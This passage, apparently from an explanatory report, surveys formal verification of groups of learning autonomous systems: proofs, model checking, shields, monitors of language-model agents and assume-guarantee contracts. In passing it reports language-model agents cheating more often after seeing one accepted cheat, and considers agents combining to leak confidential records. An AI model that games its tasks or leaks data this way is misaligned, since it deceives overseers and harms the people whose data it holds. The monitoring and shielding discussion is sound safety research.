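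*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) lists, as a subject for future research, guarantees that would hold for any new plan an agent acquired. It also suggests that an agent could itself use verification techniques to check a new plan against its safety constraints before adopting it.

Limits on learning can cause delays. B must wait at least 12 seconds whenever A slows down, although it could have got through the doorway in five. The fixed rule also works only if B recognises A. If B does this with a network that is still learning, the guarantee depends on acquired knowledge.

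### Proving it again after every update

Engineers could also let the systems learn, and repeat the proof each time they do. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, develops this approach for agents whose plans are finite-state automata, each with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. In her main example, one planetary rover collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which takes them to a lander. When any of the three changes its plan, one agent combines all the plans and checks the result. If the check fails, the counterexample helps the agent choose a different change or repair the plan.

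Gordon wants the check to be quick enough for agents to run while they work. She proves that some kinds of change can never break certain classes of property, so agents can skip the check in those cases. For example, if a robot only gives up one of its options, the group can do nothing new, so "never both inside" must still hold. Progress is no longer guaranteed, because the robot may have given up its only way through.

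For changes without such a guarantee, Gordon's methods recheck only what the change could have affected. In her experiments, one method was up to half a billion times as fast as verifying everything from scratch. These results depend on small, explicit plans and a known list of possible changes. A training step in a neural network may adjust millions of weights at once, and it is rarely clear which parts of the network's behaviour remain unchanged.

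Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, keep the plans explicit and confine learning to descriptions of what each action requires and achieves. In their example, a Mars rover finds its usual route blocked. If its existing actions cannot achieve the same result, the rover learns a new description, for example that the journey now takes longer. A planner then patches the description into the existing plan, and a model checker verifies the new plan before the rover relies on it.

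This was a research proposal, not a working system. Stringer and colleagues concede that nobody could directly verify the learning algorithms themselves. They also say the approach may not suit systems such as drones, for which learning from failure is unsafe and a controlled stop would be better.

A proof about a group of interacting systems has to be repeated each time one of them updates, and finished before the next update. If ten systems each update once a day at evenly spaced times, each proof must be finished within 2.4 hours. The time a proof takes can also grow exponentially with the number of systems.

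Checking each update against the current group is also not enough. In the doorway example, each robot's new policy is safe with the other's old one, so both updates would pass, but the robots would collide once both were installed. Ten systems that each have an old and a new version can form 1,024 combinations. Someone must either check them all or admit one update at a time, and competing owners may not agree on who that should be.

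Leahy and colleagues suggest that a learning system should work out how much its changes have weakened the original verification, and warn its users. More ambitiously, it might redo the verification by running new tests or simulations. But they point out that the component doing this would also have to be verified.

### Relying on a part that does not learn

The remaining option is to leave the learned behaviour unproved and find a fixed component that can guarantee the property by itself. Topcu and colleagues recommend designs that limit the influence of parts that are hard to verify, such as neural networks, and rigorously check their outputs. One such design is a shield, which removes dangerous actions regardless of which policy proposed them.

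At the doorway, the fixed component could be an automatic brake on each robot. Suppose braking reduces a robot's speed by 1 metre per second every second. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second then needs two metres to stop, and one travelling at 1 metre per second needs half a metre. If the robots reliably detect each other at four metres, they will stop in time. The proof concerns the brakes, the sensors and the grip of the floor, none of which depends on what either robot has learned.

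The robots are now facing each other in the doorway, and neither can move forward. The brakes guarantee safety but not progress, because one robot has to back up and the brakes do not determine which. If the robots use what they have learned to decide, the progress property again depends on acquired knowledge.

A shared rule can sometimes spare autonomous systems from having to predict each other's behaviour. Fisher and colleagues verified the decision-making of an unmanned aircraft against a few of Britain's Rules of the Air. One of these requires two aircraft approaching each other head-on to turn right, so that they pass each other if both comply. The rule also works for aircraft with different owners, since the regulator imposes it on everybody. But learning would be most useful in situations the rule-makers left out, and there the rule doesn't help.

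### Can proof at design time be enough?

Researchers disagree about how much these remedies can achieve. Sifakis and Harel write that formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems "is not feasible". They think only simulation and testing can realistically assess a whole system, and they want components that detect and respond to trouble while the system is running to provide more of the protection. Sifakis wrote in 2026 that comprehensive formal validation was "currently out of reach".

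Their main argument against proof is about groups of unlimited size, not learning. If a group can have any number of members, there may be no general procedure for deciding whether a property holds, even if each member has only finitely many states. Members that come and go, move around and reorganise themselves make the problem harder still.

This rules out a method that works for every group, but not a proof about a particular one, such as two robots at a doorway. Sifakis himself thought in 2018 that practically useful results were worth looking for despite the general limits. "Not feasible" may be a fair judgement about city traffic, where nobody knows in advance who will take part, but it is too strong for a warehouse with a fixed fleet and a single owner.

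Fisher and colleagues are more optimistic because they verify only an agent's choices, not the outcomes of those choices. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends this approach, partly because the checking is done beforehand and does not slow the agent down.

Fisher and colleagues used this approach to try to prove that a satellite would always return to its path, and discovered that it might try to go to two places at once if a new instruction arrived while it was recovering from a fault. Their proofs cover every input the agent could receive, so they remain valid when other systems learn.

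But such proofs do not protect against false beliefs, which caused the collision at the doorway. A believed that B would wait, and B believed that A would arrive too late to matter, so neither knowingly chose an unsafe action. In a group of learning systems, whether anybody gets hurt can depend on the accuracy of the agents' beliefs. Fisher and colleagues treat that accuracy as a separate problem, which they do not address, and they acknowledge that they had not considered learning in any detail.

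The two sides disagree less than their strongest statements suggest. Dennis and Fisher, with Leahy and colleagues, accepted that learning can invalidate the initial verification and described the verification of opaque, changing components as unsolved. Sifakis and Harel want proofs for parts of the system, such as collision avoidance.

Sifakis and Harel recommend "relative verification", in which engineers verify the conventional components while assuming that the learned ones are correct. It is less clear what "correct" would mean for a learned component. They expect that any definition would have to be probabilistic, so the combined result would be weaker than an ordinary proof.

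Topcu and colleagues propose that engineers verify a system provisionally, then keep checking the assumptions and revising the design after deployment. They also say that nobody should deploy autonomous systems on a large scale without assurance, but that complete assurance is impossible without large-scale deployment. Learning makes this dilemma worse because the systems acquire much of the knowledge that engineers would need to examine only after working together for some time.

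Acquired knowledge therefore prevents engineers from proving once, before delivery, that a group of freely learning systems with different owners will never fail. Other forms of fault avoidance are still possible. A fixed right-of-way rule would have prevented the collision at the doorway, and designers could have chosen and verified it before either robot had learned anything. Engineers can also find and remove faults in decision programs, brakes and limits on learning. But if the systems can go on learning outside such limits, engineers cannot show in advance that no faults remain, because some faults will arise only later.

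## How far can a whole group be checked by model checking?

If the owners of a group can freeze everything its members have learned, the members' policies stop changing and the group behaves like one large program. A model checker could in principle follow every step that program can take, including interactions nobody had thought of, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check.

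### How the number of states grows

A joint state records the state of every member at the same moment. If five systems can each be in 1,000 states, the number of joint states can be as high as

1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵

Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. A checker that examined a million joint states per second would need almost 32 years to check them all, and storing each one in 50 bits would take about six million gigabytes. A sixth system would multiply both figures by 1,000.

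These are upper limits, since a group may never reach most of its joint states. The two delivery robots at the doorway follow such strict rules that they reach only three joint states. Systems that rarely constrain one another can reach nearly every combination, so a loosely connected group can be harder to search than a tightly coordinated one. The search is a little easier if all five systems run the same program, because it then makes no difference which of them is in which state, and the 10¹⁵ joint states shrink to about 8.4 × 10¹².

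The model must also contain the right members. Esterle, Porter and Woodcock (2021), in *Verification and Uncertainties in Self-integrating System*, imagine four robots from one owner assembling themselves into a fixed shape. Three have joined up when a robot from another developer takes the fourth place. If the three don't recognise it as part of the structure, the remaining robot may attach itself too and spoil the shape. A model of only the original four robots doesn't contain this state, so even an exhaustive search of the model would miss the failure.

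Model checking also leaves Rushby's problem of unstated requirements unsolved. In *Formal Verification of Emergent Properties*, Boumaza, Tolba and Ober (2021) point out that simulation explores behaviour at random and may miss an emergent property, but formal verification requires somebody to define the property first. They used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, on a model of Boids, simulated birds that flock by following a few simple rules. Flocking is a well-known result of those rules, so they already knew which property to define.

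### What the hardness results assume

Better software can postpone state explosion, but mathematicians have shown that some of these problems are hard for every possible method. The results are easy to misquote because each depends on what the checker receives as input and on what the agents can see and remember. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on verifying language model agents, collects the main results. The table adds the assumptions behind each result and a case the survey leaves out, in which agents have no memory.

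| Question | Assumptions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do several programs running together have a given temporal property? | Each program has finitely many states, and the input is the separate programs | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a coalition force a goal written in ATL? | Every agent sees the whole state, and the input lists all joint states and moves | Polynomial |
| Can a coalition force a goal written in ATL*? | The same | 2EXPTIME-complete |
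| Can a coalition force a goal written in ATL? | Agents see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen | Undecidable |
| Can a coalition force a goal written in ATL? | Agents see only part of the state and remember nothing | Decidable |

The first row applies to fixed policies. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it, in any amount of time, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, such as its square. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in that class. The input here is small, because five programs with 1,000 states each have only 5,000 states to write down.

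The halving method lets a checker use very little memory. Suppose the checker has to find out whether the group can get from its starting state to a collision within 2⁵⁰ steps, which is more steps than there are joint states. It tries every joint state as a halfway point, checking whether the group can reach that state within 2⁴⁹ steps and then reach the collision within another 2⁴⁹. It splits each half in the same way. It never has to store more than about 50 halfway states at once, but it repeats so much work that it takes far longer than a plain search.

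Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, is for a different question: what some members could bring about, whatever the rest do. This is useful to an owner who controls only part of a group. The expression ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "A has a strategy that ensures". At the doorway:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬(inA ∧ inB) is true, because A can always wait.

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F passedA is false, because B might enter whenever A does.

⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F (passedA ∧ passedB) is true, because the two robots can settle who goes first.

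The first of these stays true whatever B learns. A can therefore guarantee safety alone but needs B's cooperation to guarantee progress.

Checking an ATL formula takes time polynomial in the length of the formula and the size of the game structure, which is the full list of joint states and the moves between them. The game structure can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so a table in the survey is misleading when it lists the time as polynomial in the number of agents. If each of five agents has four possible actions in every joint state, there are 1,024 joint actions per state, and a structure with 10¹⁵ joint states could have about 10¹⁸ moves.

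In ATL, only one temporal operator can follow each ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩. ATL* allows any combination, so an engineer can ask whether A has a single strategy that always avoids collisions and also gets A through if B ever waits. However, model checking becomes 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. For n = 5 that is about four billion, and for n = 6 it is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Because this growth depends on the formula's length, checking a short formula may still be manageable.

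### When no method can always give an answer

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the correct answer in every case. Researchers had accepted for years, based on unpublished work by Yannakakis, that model checking ATL is undecidable when agents have imperfect information and perfect recall. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) supplied a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

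Dima and Ţiplea start from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and turn it into a game with finitely many states and three agents. Agents 1 and 2 form a coalition that has to keep a condition true for ever. Agent 3 sees everything and can send the game down different branches. Agents 1 and 2 each see only one yes-or-no signal, so they often cannot tell two histories apart and must then take the same action in both. These forced repetitions carry information from one branch to the next, so the coalition can keep the condition true only if its actions across all the branches reproduce the machine's successive steps. If the machine halts, the coalition runs out of safe actions. The coalition can therefore succeed exactly when the machine runs for ever, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it does.

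This result holds even with three agents and a simple "always" goal, but it concerns whether a suitable strategy exists among all those with unlimited memory. If the engineer already has the agents' policies, and each uses finite memory, the problem falls under the first row of the table, where an algorithm exists but may take too long.

Dantas and colleagues consider the undecidable case the realistic one for language model agents, because these agents do not observe one another's internal reasoning. They are right about imperfect information. Perfect recall is more doubtful, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once and its files take up finite space. In principle, we could treat the agent's memory as part of its state, which would make the problem decidable. But as we saw with the 1,000-word memory file, the number of possible contents can be so large that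 the problem is no easier in practice.

The search becomes finite if agents have no memory. An agent that can distinguish ten situations and has four actions in each has 4¹⁰, or about a million, memoryless strategies. A coalition of two such agents has about 10¹² pairs of strategies, and a checker could try them all. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in _Decidability results for ATL* with imperfect information and perfect recall_, write that most research has removed memory or changed the meaning of the logic in some other way. They prove that model checking remains decidable for agents with perfect memory if their observations form a hierarchy, in which each agent sees at least as much as the one below it. A warehouse with a central controller might be organised like this. Competing companies' robots probably would not be, because each has sensors and records that the others cannot see.

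### Tools for groups of a known size

Several programs can check groups that are not too large. One of the best known is MCMAS, a model checker from Imperial College London for systems of interacting agents. The engineer describes each agent separately by listing its private states, the actions available in each state, and how its state changes after all the agents have acted. MCMAS then works out the group's joint behaviour and checks it against properties written in temporal logic or ATL.

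Symbolic model checking handles whole sets of joint states as logical formulas instead of examining the states one at a time. Fifty yes-or-no variables have about 10¹⁵ combinations, but the formula "the first variable is false" describes half of them. This works well if the reachable states follow a regular pattern, but otherwise the formulas can become too large to store.

MCMAS can also check what agents know, in a technical sense. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent. If robot B's sensors cannot distinguish a waiting robot from one that is about to enter, B never knows that A will wait. An engineer could use MCMAS to test a rule such as "B enters only if it knows that A is not entering". This knowledge follows from the model, unlike the acquired knowledge that robots store. Even with a record of 300 meetings, B would not know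 what A will do in the next one if the model allowed A to behave differently.

### Proofs for any number of members

A warehouse may add robots after the proof is complete. Parameterised verification aims to cover this case by proving a property for groups of every size at once. The general problem is undecidable, roughly because each extra member can act as another cell of computer memory. Checking groups of every size can therefore require deciding whether a program with unlimited memory ever halts.

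A cutoff is a group size for which, if the property holds at that size, it holds for groups of all sizes. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) notes that a cutoff exists for any given system and safety property, although it may be far too large to use. The paper gives an example in which no process can reach a certain state unless there are at least 16 of them. If that state is an error, engineers who tested every group of up to 15 processes would not find it. There is also no general way to calculate the cutoff, since that would solve the undecidable problem.

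Other kinds of property may have no cutoff. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) reports that many systems have none even for basic properties. Suppose delivery robots have to work in pairs and each robot works only once. Every robot can finish its job if the number of robots is even, but one will be left over if the number is odd. The answer changes with each robot added, so there is no size beyond which it stays the same.

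*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes a procedure that looks for a cutoff in a particular class of systems and then checks the resulting group with MCMAS. A cutoff may not exist, and *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) reports that an earlier procedure of this kind stops without a result in that case. The 2020 paper instead uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to reason directly about groups of unspecified size.

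Another approach is to count the members in each state and ignore which member is which. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) applies this to swarms, groups of robots that all follow the same rules.

Suppose 30 robots queue at one doorway, which now has a light. A robot may enter only when the light is green. The light turns red as the robot enters and green again when it leaves. Each robot is queuing, inside or through, so with two colours of light there are up to 2 × 3³⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁴, joint states. If an engineer records only the light's colour and how many robots are queuing, inside and through, there are at most 992 states. Recording each count as "none", "one" or "two or more" reduces this to at most 54 abstract states, whether there are 30 robots or 3,000.

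The check is now easy. At first nobody is inside and the light is green. When a robot enters, the light turns red and the count becomes "one". No other robot can enter until that one leaves, so the count never reaches "two or more". This proves that robots cannot meet in the doorway, however many there are.

The rough counts also lose information. When a robot leaves a queue of "two or more", either one robot or at least two may remain. The abstract model has to allow both, so it includes a run in which robots keep leaving but the count stays at "two or more" forever. A real queue of 30 would eventually empty if no new robots arrived. The checker would report a progress violation that cannot happen in the real system, and the engineer would need finer counts or a separate argument to rule it out.

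Some group behaviour appears only in groups of a certain size or larger. For example, a heavy shelf might move only when at least three robots are holding it. Each robot searches until it finds the shelf and then keeps hold of it. One or two robots will never move the shelf, but any group of three or more will. Three is the emergence threshold, the smallest size at which the property holds for that group and all larger ones. If extra robots could block one another's way to the shelf, there might be no such threshold.

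Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, give a procedure that decides whether a swarm has an emergent property in this sense, and it is always correct for the class of swarms they define. They apply it to the Beta aggregation algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. A robot turns back if it loses contact with another robot and too few of its remaining neighbours can still reach that robot. No robot knows where the whole swarm is, so staying together is a property of the group.

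Kouvaros and Lomuscio extended the method to agreement between agents. In *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, they build a finite model that represents swarms of any size and use it to verify consensus protocols, the rules by which agents settle on a shared opinion. Flint and colleagues also found size thresholds in their language model populations, but they found them by simulation, and their agents chose words with measured probabilities instead of following a predefined protocol.

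Learning is a particular problem for these methods because they depend on having many copies of a few types of member. A warehouse might start with 30 identical robots, but if each one learns from different encounters, there may soon be 30 types with one robot each, and counting the robots of each type would no longer reduce the work of checking.

### Checking only behaviour in equilibrium

When a group's policies are not fixed, ordinary model checking includes behaviour that makes no sense for any member, such as robot A waiting for ever at an empty doorway. Michael Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez and colleagues developed rational verification to exclude such cases. The engineer specifies each member's goal in temporal logic and leaves its policy open. A combination of policies is an equilibrium if no member that misses its goal could achieve it by changing its own policy alone. The checker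 determines whether a property holds in at least one equilibrium, or in all of them.

Suppose each delivery robot's goal is to get through the doorway without a collision. In each of the twelve bad combinations of rules, at least one robot that fails could have succeeded by following a different rule, so only the four good combinations are equilibria. Safety and progress hold in every equilibrium, but in only a quarter of all combinations.

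This is attractive for learning systems because an engineer may know their goals before deployment but cannot know what policies they will learn. If each member learns a policy it cannot improve on, the group is in equilibrium and the proof applies, whichever of the four combinations the robots have learned.

But learners may never reach any of the four good combinations. Suppose both robots start by going first and collide. Each concludes that it should give way, so at the next meeting both wait. Each then concludes that it should go first, and they collide again. Every change is a sensible response to the other robot's last policy, yet the robots keep alternating between two bad combinations. The spirals and chaotic cycles in simple games show the same problem.

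Even learners that settle may not be in equilibrium. The pairs of pricing programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained had stopped changing, although more profitable policies were usually available. A property proved for every equilibrium need not hold for those pairs. Rational verification also requires a lot of computation, since its main problems are 2EXPTIME-complete in general when goals are written in temporal logic. It seems most useful as a test of the incentives. If even the equilibria are unsafe, the designers should change the goals or the rules before they let the systems learn.

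### Groups controlled by neural networks

So far, each member has had a finite list of states. A neural network's inputs and outputs are usually treated as real numbers, so a checker cannot list them all. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) reason about whole ranges of numbers instead. Their method is the first to cover groups of networks with memory for any property in linear temporal logic, which describes what happens along each possible run.

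The method relies on networks with simple artificial neurons, such as those that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each neuron follows one of two straight-line formulas. The method first works out a range for each neuron's output from the ranges of its inputs. This is quick, but the ranges may be too wide to settle the question. If so, an optimisation program looks for a combination of formulas that leads to a violation. Four agents with 16 neurons each can involve 64 choices between two formulas per time step, or 576 over nine steps.

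Hosseini and colleagues prove that checking a property over a fixed number of steps is decidable, but that checking it over an unlimited number of steps is undecidable in general. In some cases they can still prove that a system is always safe by finding an inductive invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state and that the system can never leave. If every state in the set is safe, so is the system. In one test, they proved that a single network with two layers of 16 neurons would always keep a pole balanced on a moving cart.

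The group tests were much smaller. Two or four agents had to spread out over the same number of landmarks without colliding. A network with two layers of eight neurons, or a few hundred weights, controlled each agent. The agents could start anywhere in a square, and the checks covered up to nine time steps. Running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The tests checked only whether one agent would reach a landmark and whether it would stay there, not whether agents would collide.

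These proofs still include the networks' memories in the model, so the results cover everything each agent could have remembered over those nine steps. They are a small example of proving a property for all the knowledge a system might acquire while its weights stay fixed. Checking has also become faster. For a lunar landing task with one agent and two layers of 32 neurons, checking ten steps took 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 for an earlier method. But language models have billions of weights, and nothing in these results suggests that the method could scale to that size.

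### Language model agents as unpredictable oracles

Researchers who verify language model agents therefore leave the language model out of the proof. Dantas and colleagues found 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents' plans, and only two verify multi-agent systems. In one, a language model divides manufacturing tasks among several robots, and the resulting plan is checked for collisions and for tasks in the wrong order. The other is AgentVerify. Dantas and colleagues criticise both for reducing the group to a single automaton instead of treating it as separate systems acting at the same time.

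A single automaton can be a valid model of a group, and the doorway proof also combined two robots into one model. Such a model is faithful if it is built from the separate members and includes every order in which they might act. If it allows only one order, it can miss conflicts such as two agents overwriting each other's changes to a file. To show what a coalition could force, it also needs a record of which member controls which action.

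The count of two studies is probably a little low. One person selected the studies, and when the team repeated the search a few months later, they found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed. Dantas and colleagues also mention two recent projects outside the 38: a model checker for ATL* and a formally verified program that detects conflicts between language model agents working at the same time.

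In *AgentVerify*, Fang (2026) treats the language model as a non-deterministic oracle, so at each decision the formal model allows every choice that the surrounding software permits. Fang models that software, which passes the language model's decisions to tools, memory and people, as an automaton. Small additions to the software record each event, and a handwritten function assigns the event to one of about 120 states according to the kind of operation and the resource involved. Fang provides 23 templates for properties in linear temporal logic. One requires human approval immediately before any high-risk tool call, and another forbids the agent from sending an email after deleting something.

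Like other proofs that allow for anything a system might learn, this one does not depend on the language model's weights or memory. But it is a proof about the surrounding software. Where that software lets the agent do something harmful, the checker can report only that the harm is possible.

An oracle has no probabilities, so an action that the language model takes every day looks the same as one it would almost never take. *AgentGuard* (2025) instead observes an agent as it runs and learns a probabilistic model of its behaviour, which can be used to estimate how likely a failure is. Those estimates depend on what the agent has done so far and have to be updated when its behaviour changes.

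Fang's experiments used one GPT-4-turbo agent with 15 tools in 15 artificial scenarios, so they do not show that a group can be verified this way. The most accurate method checked a recording of each finished run, which is much easier than searching every possible run. It scored 86.7%, missing two of the 15 violations. A simpler method, which checked conditions before and after each action but ignored the sequence of actions, missed three. The difference between these two methods was not statistically significant. The version that monitored the agent as it worked missed 14, because many violations took longer than the period it was set to check.

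Fang acknowledges that methods for single agents do not extend naturally to several unpredictable oracles that share resources. Five agents with 120 states each would have about 25 billion joint states, which is large but perhaps manageable for methods that handle whole sets of states at once. Ten such agents would have more than 10²⁰. Somebody would also have to write the formal model. Language models can help, but Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language and produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time, while only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model translated 34.2% correctly. Newer models may do better, but a proof would not reveal that the problem had been mistranslated.

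A model like Fang's leaves out the content of what agents write, which is its most serious loss for groups. It records an event as "write to memory" or "call this tool", perhaps with a label for sensitive data. Vaid's agents cheated far more often after reading one accepted cheat, but the model treats each agent as an oracle that can cheat or not at any moment, so reading the record doesn't change what the model allows. OpenAI's agents would likewise appear as programs reading from and writing to a package service, whatever their messages said.

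## Can guarantees about each system add up to a guarantee about the group?

Checking a whole group at once quickly becomes impractical as the group grows, but engineers can check the members one at a time and combine the results. Each check then needs an assumption about how the other members behave.

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each system has a contract that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. Each assumption comes from another system's guarantee. The notation ⟨P⟩ X ⟨Q⟩ means that system X ensures Q in any group where P holds. Rushby's *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (2001) traces assume-guarantee reasoning to work by Misra and Chandy and by Jones in the early 1980s.

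The simplest case has one-way dependence. Suppose a fixed rule keeps robot B out of the doorway until robot A has passed, and A never turns back. Then:

⟨true⟩ B ⟨B stays out until A has passed⟩

⟨B stays out until A has passed⟩ A ⟨never both inside⟩

Together these prove that A and B are never both inside, without listing the joint states. Five systems with 1,000 states each need five fairly small checks instead of one search through up to 10¹⁵ joint states. Contracts also make updates easier. If ten systems each have an old and a new version, engineers can check 20 versions against their contracts instead of checking all 1,024 combinations.

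### When each guarantee depends on the other

Dependence often runs both ways. Rushby's example is the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for computers that have to keep working together in real time. The computers can only synchronise their clocks if they know which of them belong to the group, and they can only keep track of membership if their clocks are synchronised. It's tempting to reason as follows:

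from ⟨P₂⟩ X₁ ⟨P₁⟩ and ⟨P₁⟩ X₂ ⟨P₂⟩, conclude ⟨true⟩ X₁ ∥ X₂ ⟨P₁ ∧ P₂⟩

This rule is wrong. In Rushby's counterexample, x and y both start at 0. One program waits until y = 1 and then sets x to 1, while the other waits until x = 1 and then sets y to 1. Each program will set its variable if the other does, so both wait for ever. The same thing happens at the doorway when both robots give way. Each robot eventually gets through if the other does, but neither goes first.

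Circular reasoning can work for "never" properties if each guarantee relies only on the past. Suppose engineers have proved that each of two robots will obey a speed limit in every round, provided that both robots obeyed it in all earlier rounds. If either robot ever broke the limit, there would be a first round in which this happened. Both robots would have obeyed the limit until then, so the guarantees rule out a violation in that round. Therefore, neither robot ever breaks the limit.

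A rule from McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999) makes this argument precise. If P₁ holding up to time t ensures that P₂ holds at time t + 1, and vice versa, and both hold at the start, then both always hold. Rushby confirmed the rule with a theorem prover, but notes that the rule cannot verify every correct system.

The time delay is essential. If each robot had to obey the limit only when the other obeyed it in the *same* round, both could exceed it together without violating their guarantees, because both assumptions would be false. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives a starker counterexample, in which two systems may do anything and the same property serves as both assumption and guarantee. Each system meets its guarantee trivially, since the guarantee is already assumed, but the pair may still lack the property.

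An "eventually" property has no first moment of failure, so the argument about the first violation does not apply. McMillan showed that circular reasoning can still work if the dependencies lead back in time. In his example, a processor instruction can finish only after it receives its inputs from other instructions. Each instruction depends only on instructions that entered the processor earlier, so the chain of dependencies must end. McMillan proved that every instruction eventually finishes, for any number of registers and execution units. The proof took five small model-checking runs and 3.2 seconds on a 1990s computer.

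Numbered tickets would do the same for the doorway. The robot with ticket 7 gets through if the robot with ticket 6 does, and so on down to the robot with ticket 1, which doesn't depend on any other robot.

### Why two safe systems can still be unsafe together

Spera's theorem shows that two systems can each be safe while their combination is not. It does not rule out guarantees built from contracts, because "safe alone" is a much weaker statement than a contract and leaves out what a system might contribute to a failure that takes two systems to produce.

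Suppose one agent can read confidential records and another can send messages outside the company. To prove that they never leak the records together, an engineer has to write down that property and recognise that reading and sending can combine to violate it. To complete the proof, the engineer then needs a guarantee that prevents the combination, for example that the first agent never passes text from the records to the second.

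Assume-guarantee reasoning reduces the work of checking interactions that somebody has already thought of, but it does not discover new ones. It also helps when an engineer adds a third component to a working pair, because the contracts record the pair's assumptions and the engineer can check the new component against them.

### Why shields suit systems that learn

A contract for a learning system guarantees nothing if the system can learn to break it. A shield prevents this by restricting the system's actions, whatever its policy. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes two designs. One gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. The other lets the policy choose any action but replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

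A shield has to look further ahead than the next step. Suppose a robot is heading for a wall. It moves between zero and three squares per round and can change that number by at most one from one round to the next. A program can compute the robot's shield by working backwards from the crash:

1. If the robot has just moved three squares and has one free square left, it must now move at least two and will hit the wall. The same goes for a robot that has just moved two or three squares and has none left. The program marks these three states as dangerous.
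2. If the robot has just moved three squares and has two left, it must move two or three. Moving three hits the wall, and moving two leads to a dangerous state, so the program marks this state as well.
3. Another pass finds no more dangerous states, so the program stops.

The shield then blocks every move that hits the wall or leads to one of the four dangerous states. For example, if the robot has four free squares ahead and its previous move was two squares, it could move three without hitting anything, but the shield blocks this move because the robot could no longer stop in time.

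This calculation does not use the robot's policy or goals, so the guarantee holds during training and afterwards, even if the robot keeps learning. In a simulation by Koenighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver packages while avoiding a second drone, which the shield's model treated as if it were trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never violated the safety property. It also learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded drone needed, because it did not have to learn to avoid collisions.

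Shields are less suited to "eventually" properties, because it is hard to tell when a shield should step in. A robot that has waited for a minute might be about to move. Adding a deadline helps, because "gets through within 30 rounds" fails at a definite moment, and a shield can work backwards from that moment to determine when to step in.

### Two shields at one doorway

With two learning systems, each shield has to allow for what the other system might do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates this with an example that matches the doorway. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, the only unsafe combination is (1, 1), and the team gets the highest reward from (1, 0). If 0 means "wait" and 1 means "enter", the best outcome is for A to enter while B waits.

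A central shield that controls both robots can permit all three safe combinations, but separate shields cannot. With separate shields, each robot chooses from its own list of actions without knowing the other's choice, so any combination of listed actions can occur.

| Actions open to A | Actions open to B | Possible combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, enter | Wait, enter | All four | They can collide |
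| Wait | Wait | Wait/wait | Safe, but nobody gets through |
| Wait, enter | Wait | Wait/wait, enter/wait | Safe, and A can get through |
| Wait | Wait, enter | Wait/wait, wait/enter | Safe, and B can get through |

If each shield has to be safe whatever the other robot does, neither can permit "enter", which leaves only the second row. The robots never collide, but they can't reach the best outcome. A guarantee that B always waits makes the third row possible again, because A's shield can then permit "enter" without risking a collision.

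If B is guaranteed to wait forever, it will never get through. A guarantee that B waits until A has passed works better if the robots meet for more than one round. This is still a "never" property, because it forbids B from entering before A has passed but does not require A to pass. A could learn to stand still, and then both robots would be safe, but neither would get through.

### Certifying a whole set of guarantees

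Adalat and colleagues automate the search for such guarantees. The engineer supplies a model of the environment, the group's safety property and a list of facts that each agent's guarantee may mention. A program then builds short candidate guarantees from those facts and combines them into contracts, with one guarantee per agent. It tests each contract in four steps:

1. It rejects the contract unless the guarantees together imply the group property.
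2. It turns each guarantee into an automaton that keeps track of whether the agent has broken it.
3. It combines these automata with the model of the environment and collects all the joint states in which no guarantee is broken. It then looks for states where it can give each agent a list of actions such that every combination keeps the group inside the collection. It removes any state where this is impossible. Each removal may make other states fail the test, so it repeats the process until nothing changes.
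4. If the starting state is still in the collection, the program certifies the contract and each agent's list of actions becomes its shield.

The circular assumptions are sound because of the repetition in the third step. The group starts inside the collection and no permitted combination of actions leads out of it, so no agent can be the first to break its guarantee. The agents don't need to communicate while they act, as long as each can work out its own list from what it observes.

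Several contracts may pass. During training, a second program chooses among them. It runs the agents under one contract for five or ten episodes (complete attempts at the task) and records the team's average reward. After trying every contract, it favours those that have done well recently or that it has seldom tried. It changes contracts only between episodes, so a single proof covers each whole episode.

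A stricter contract is sometimes better than the one that leaves the agents the most freedom, because it may settle who goes first and so give the agents less to learn.

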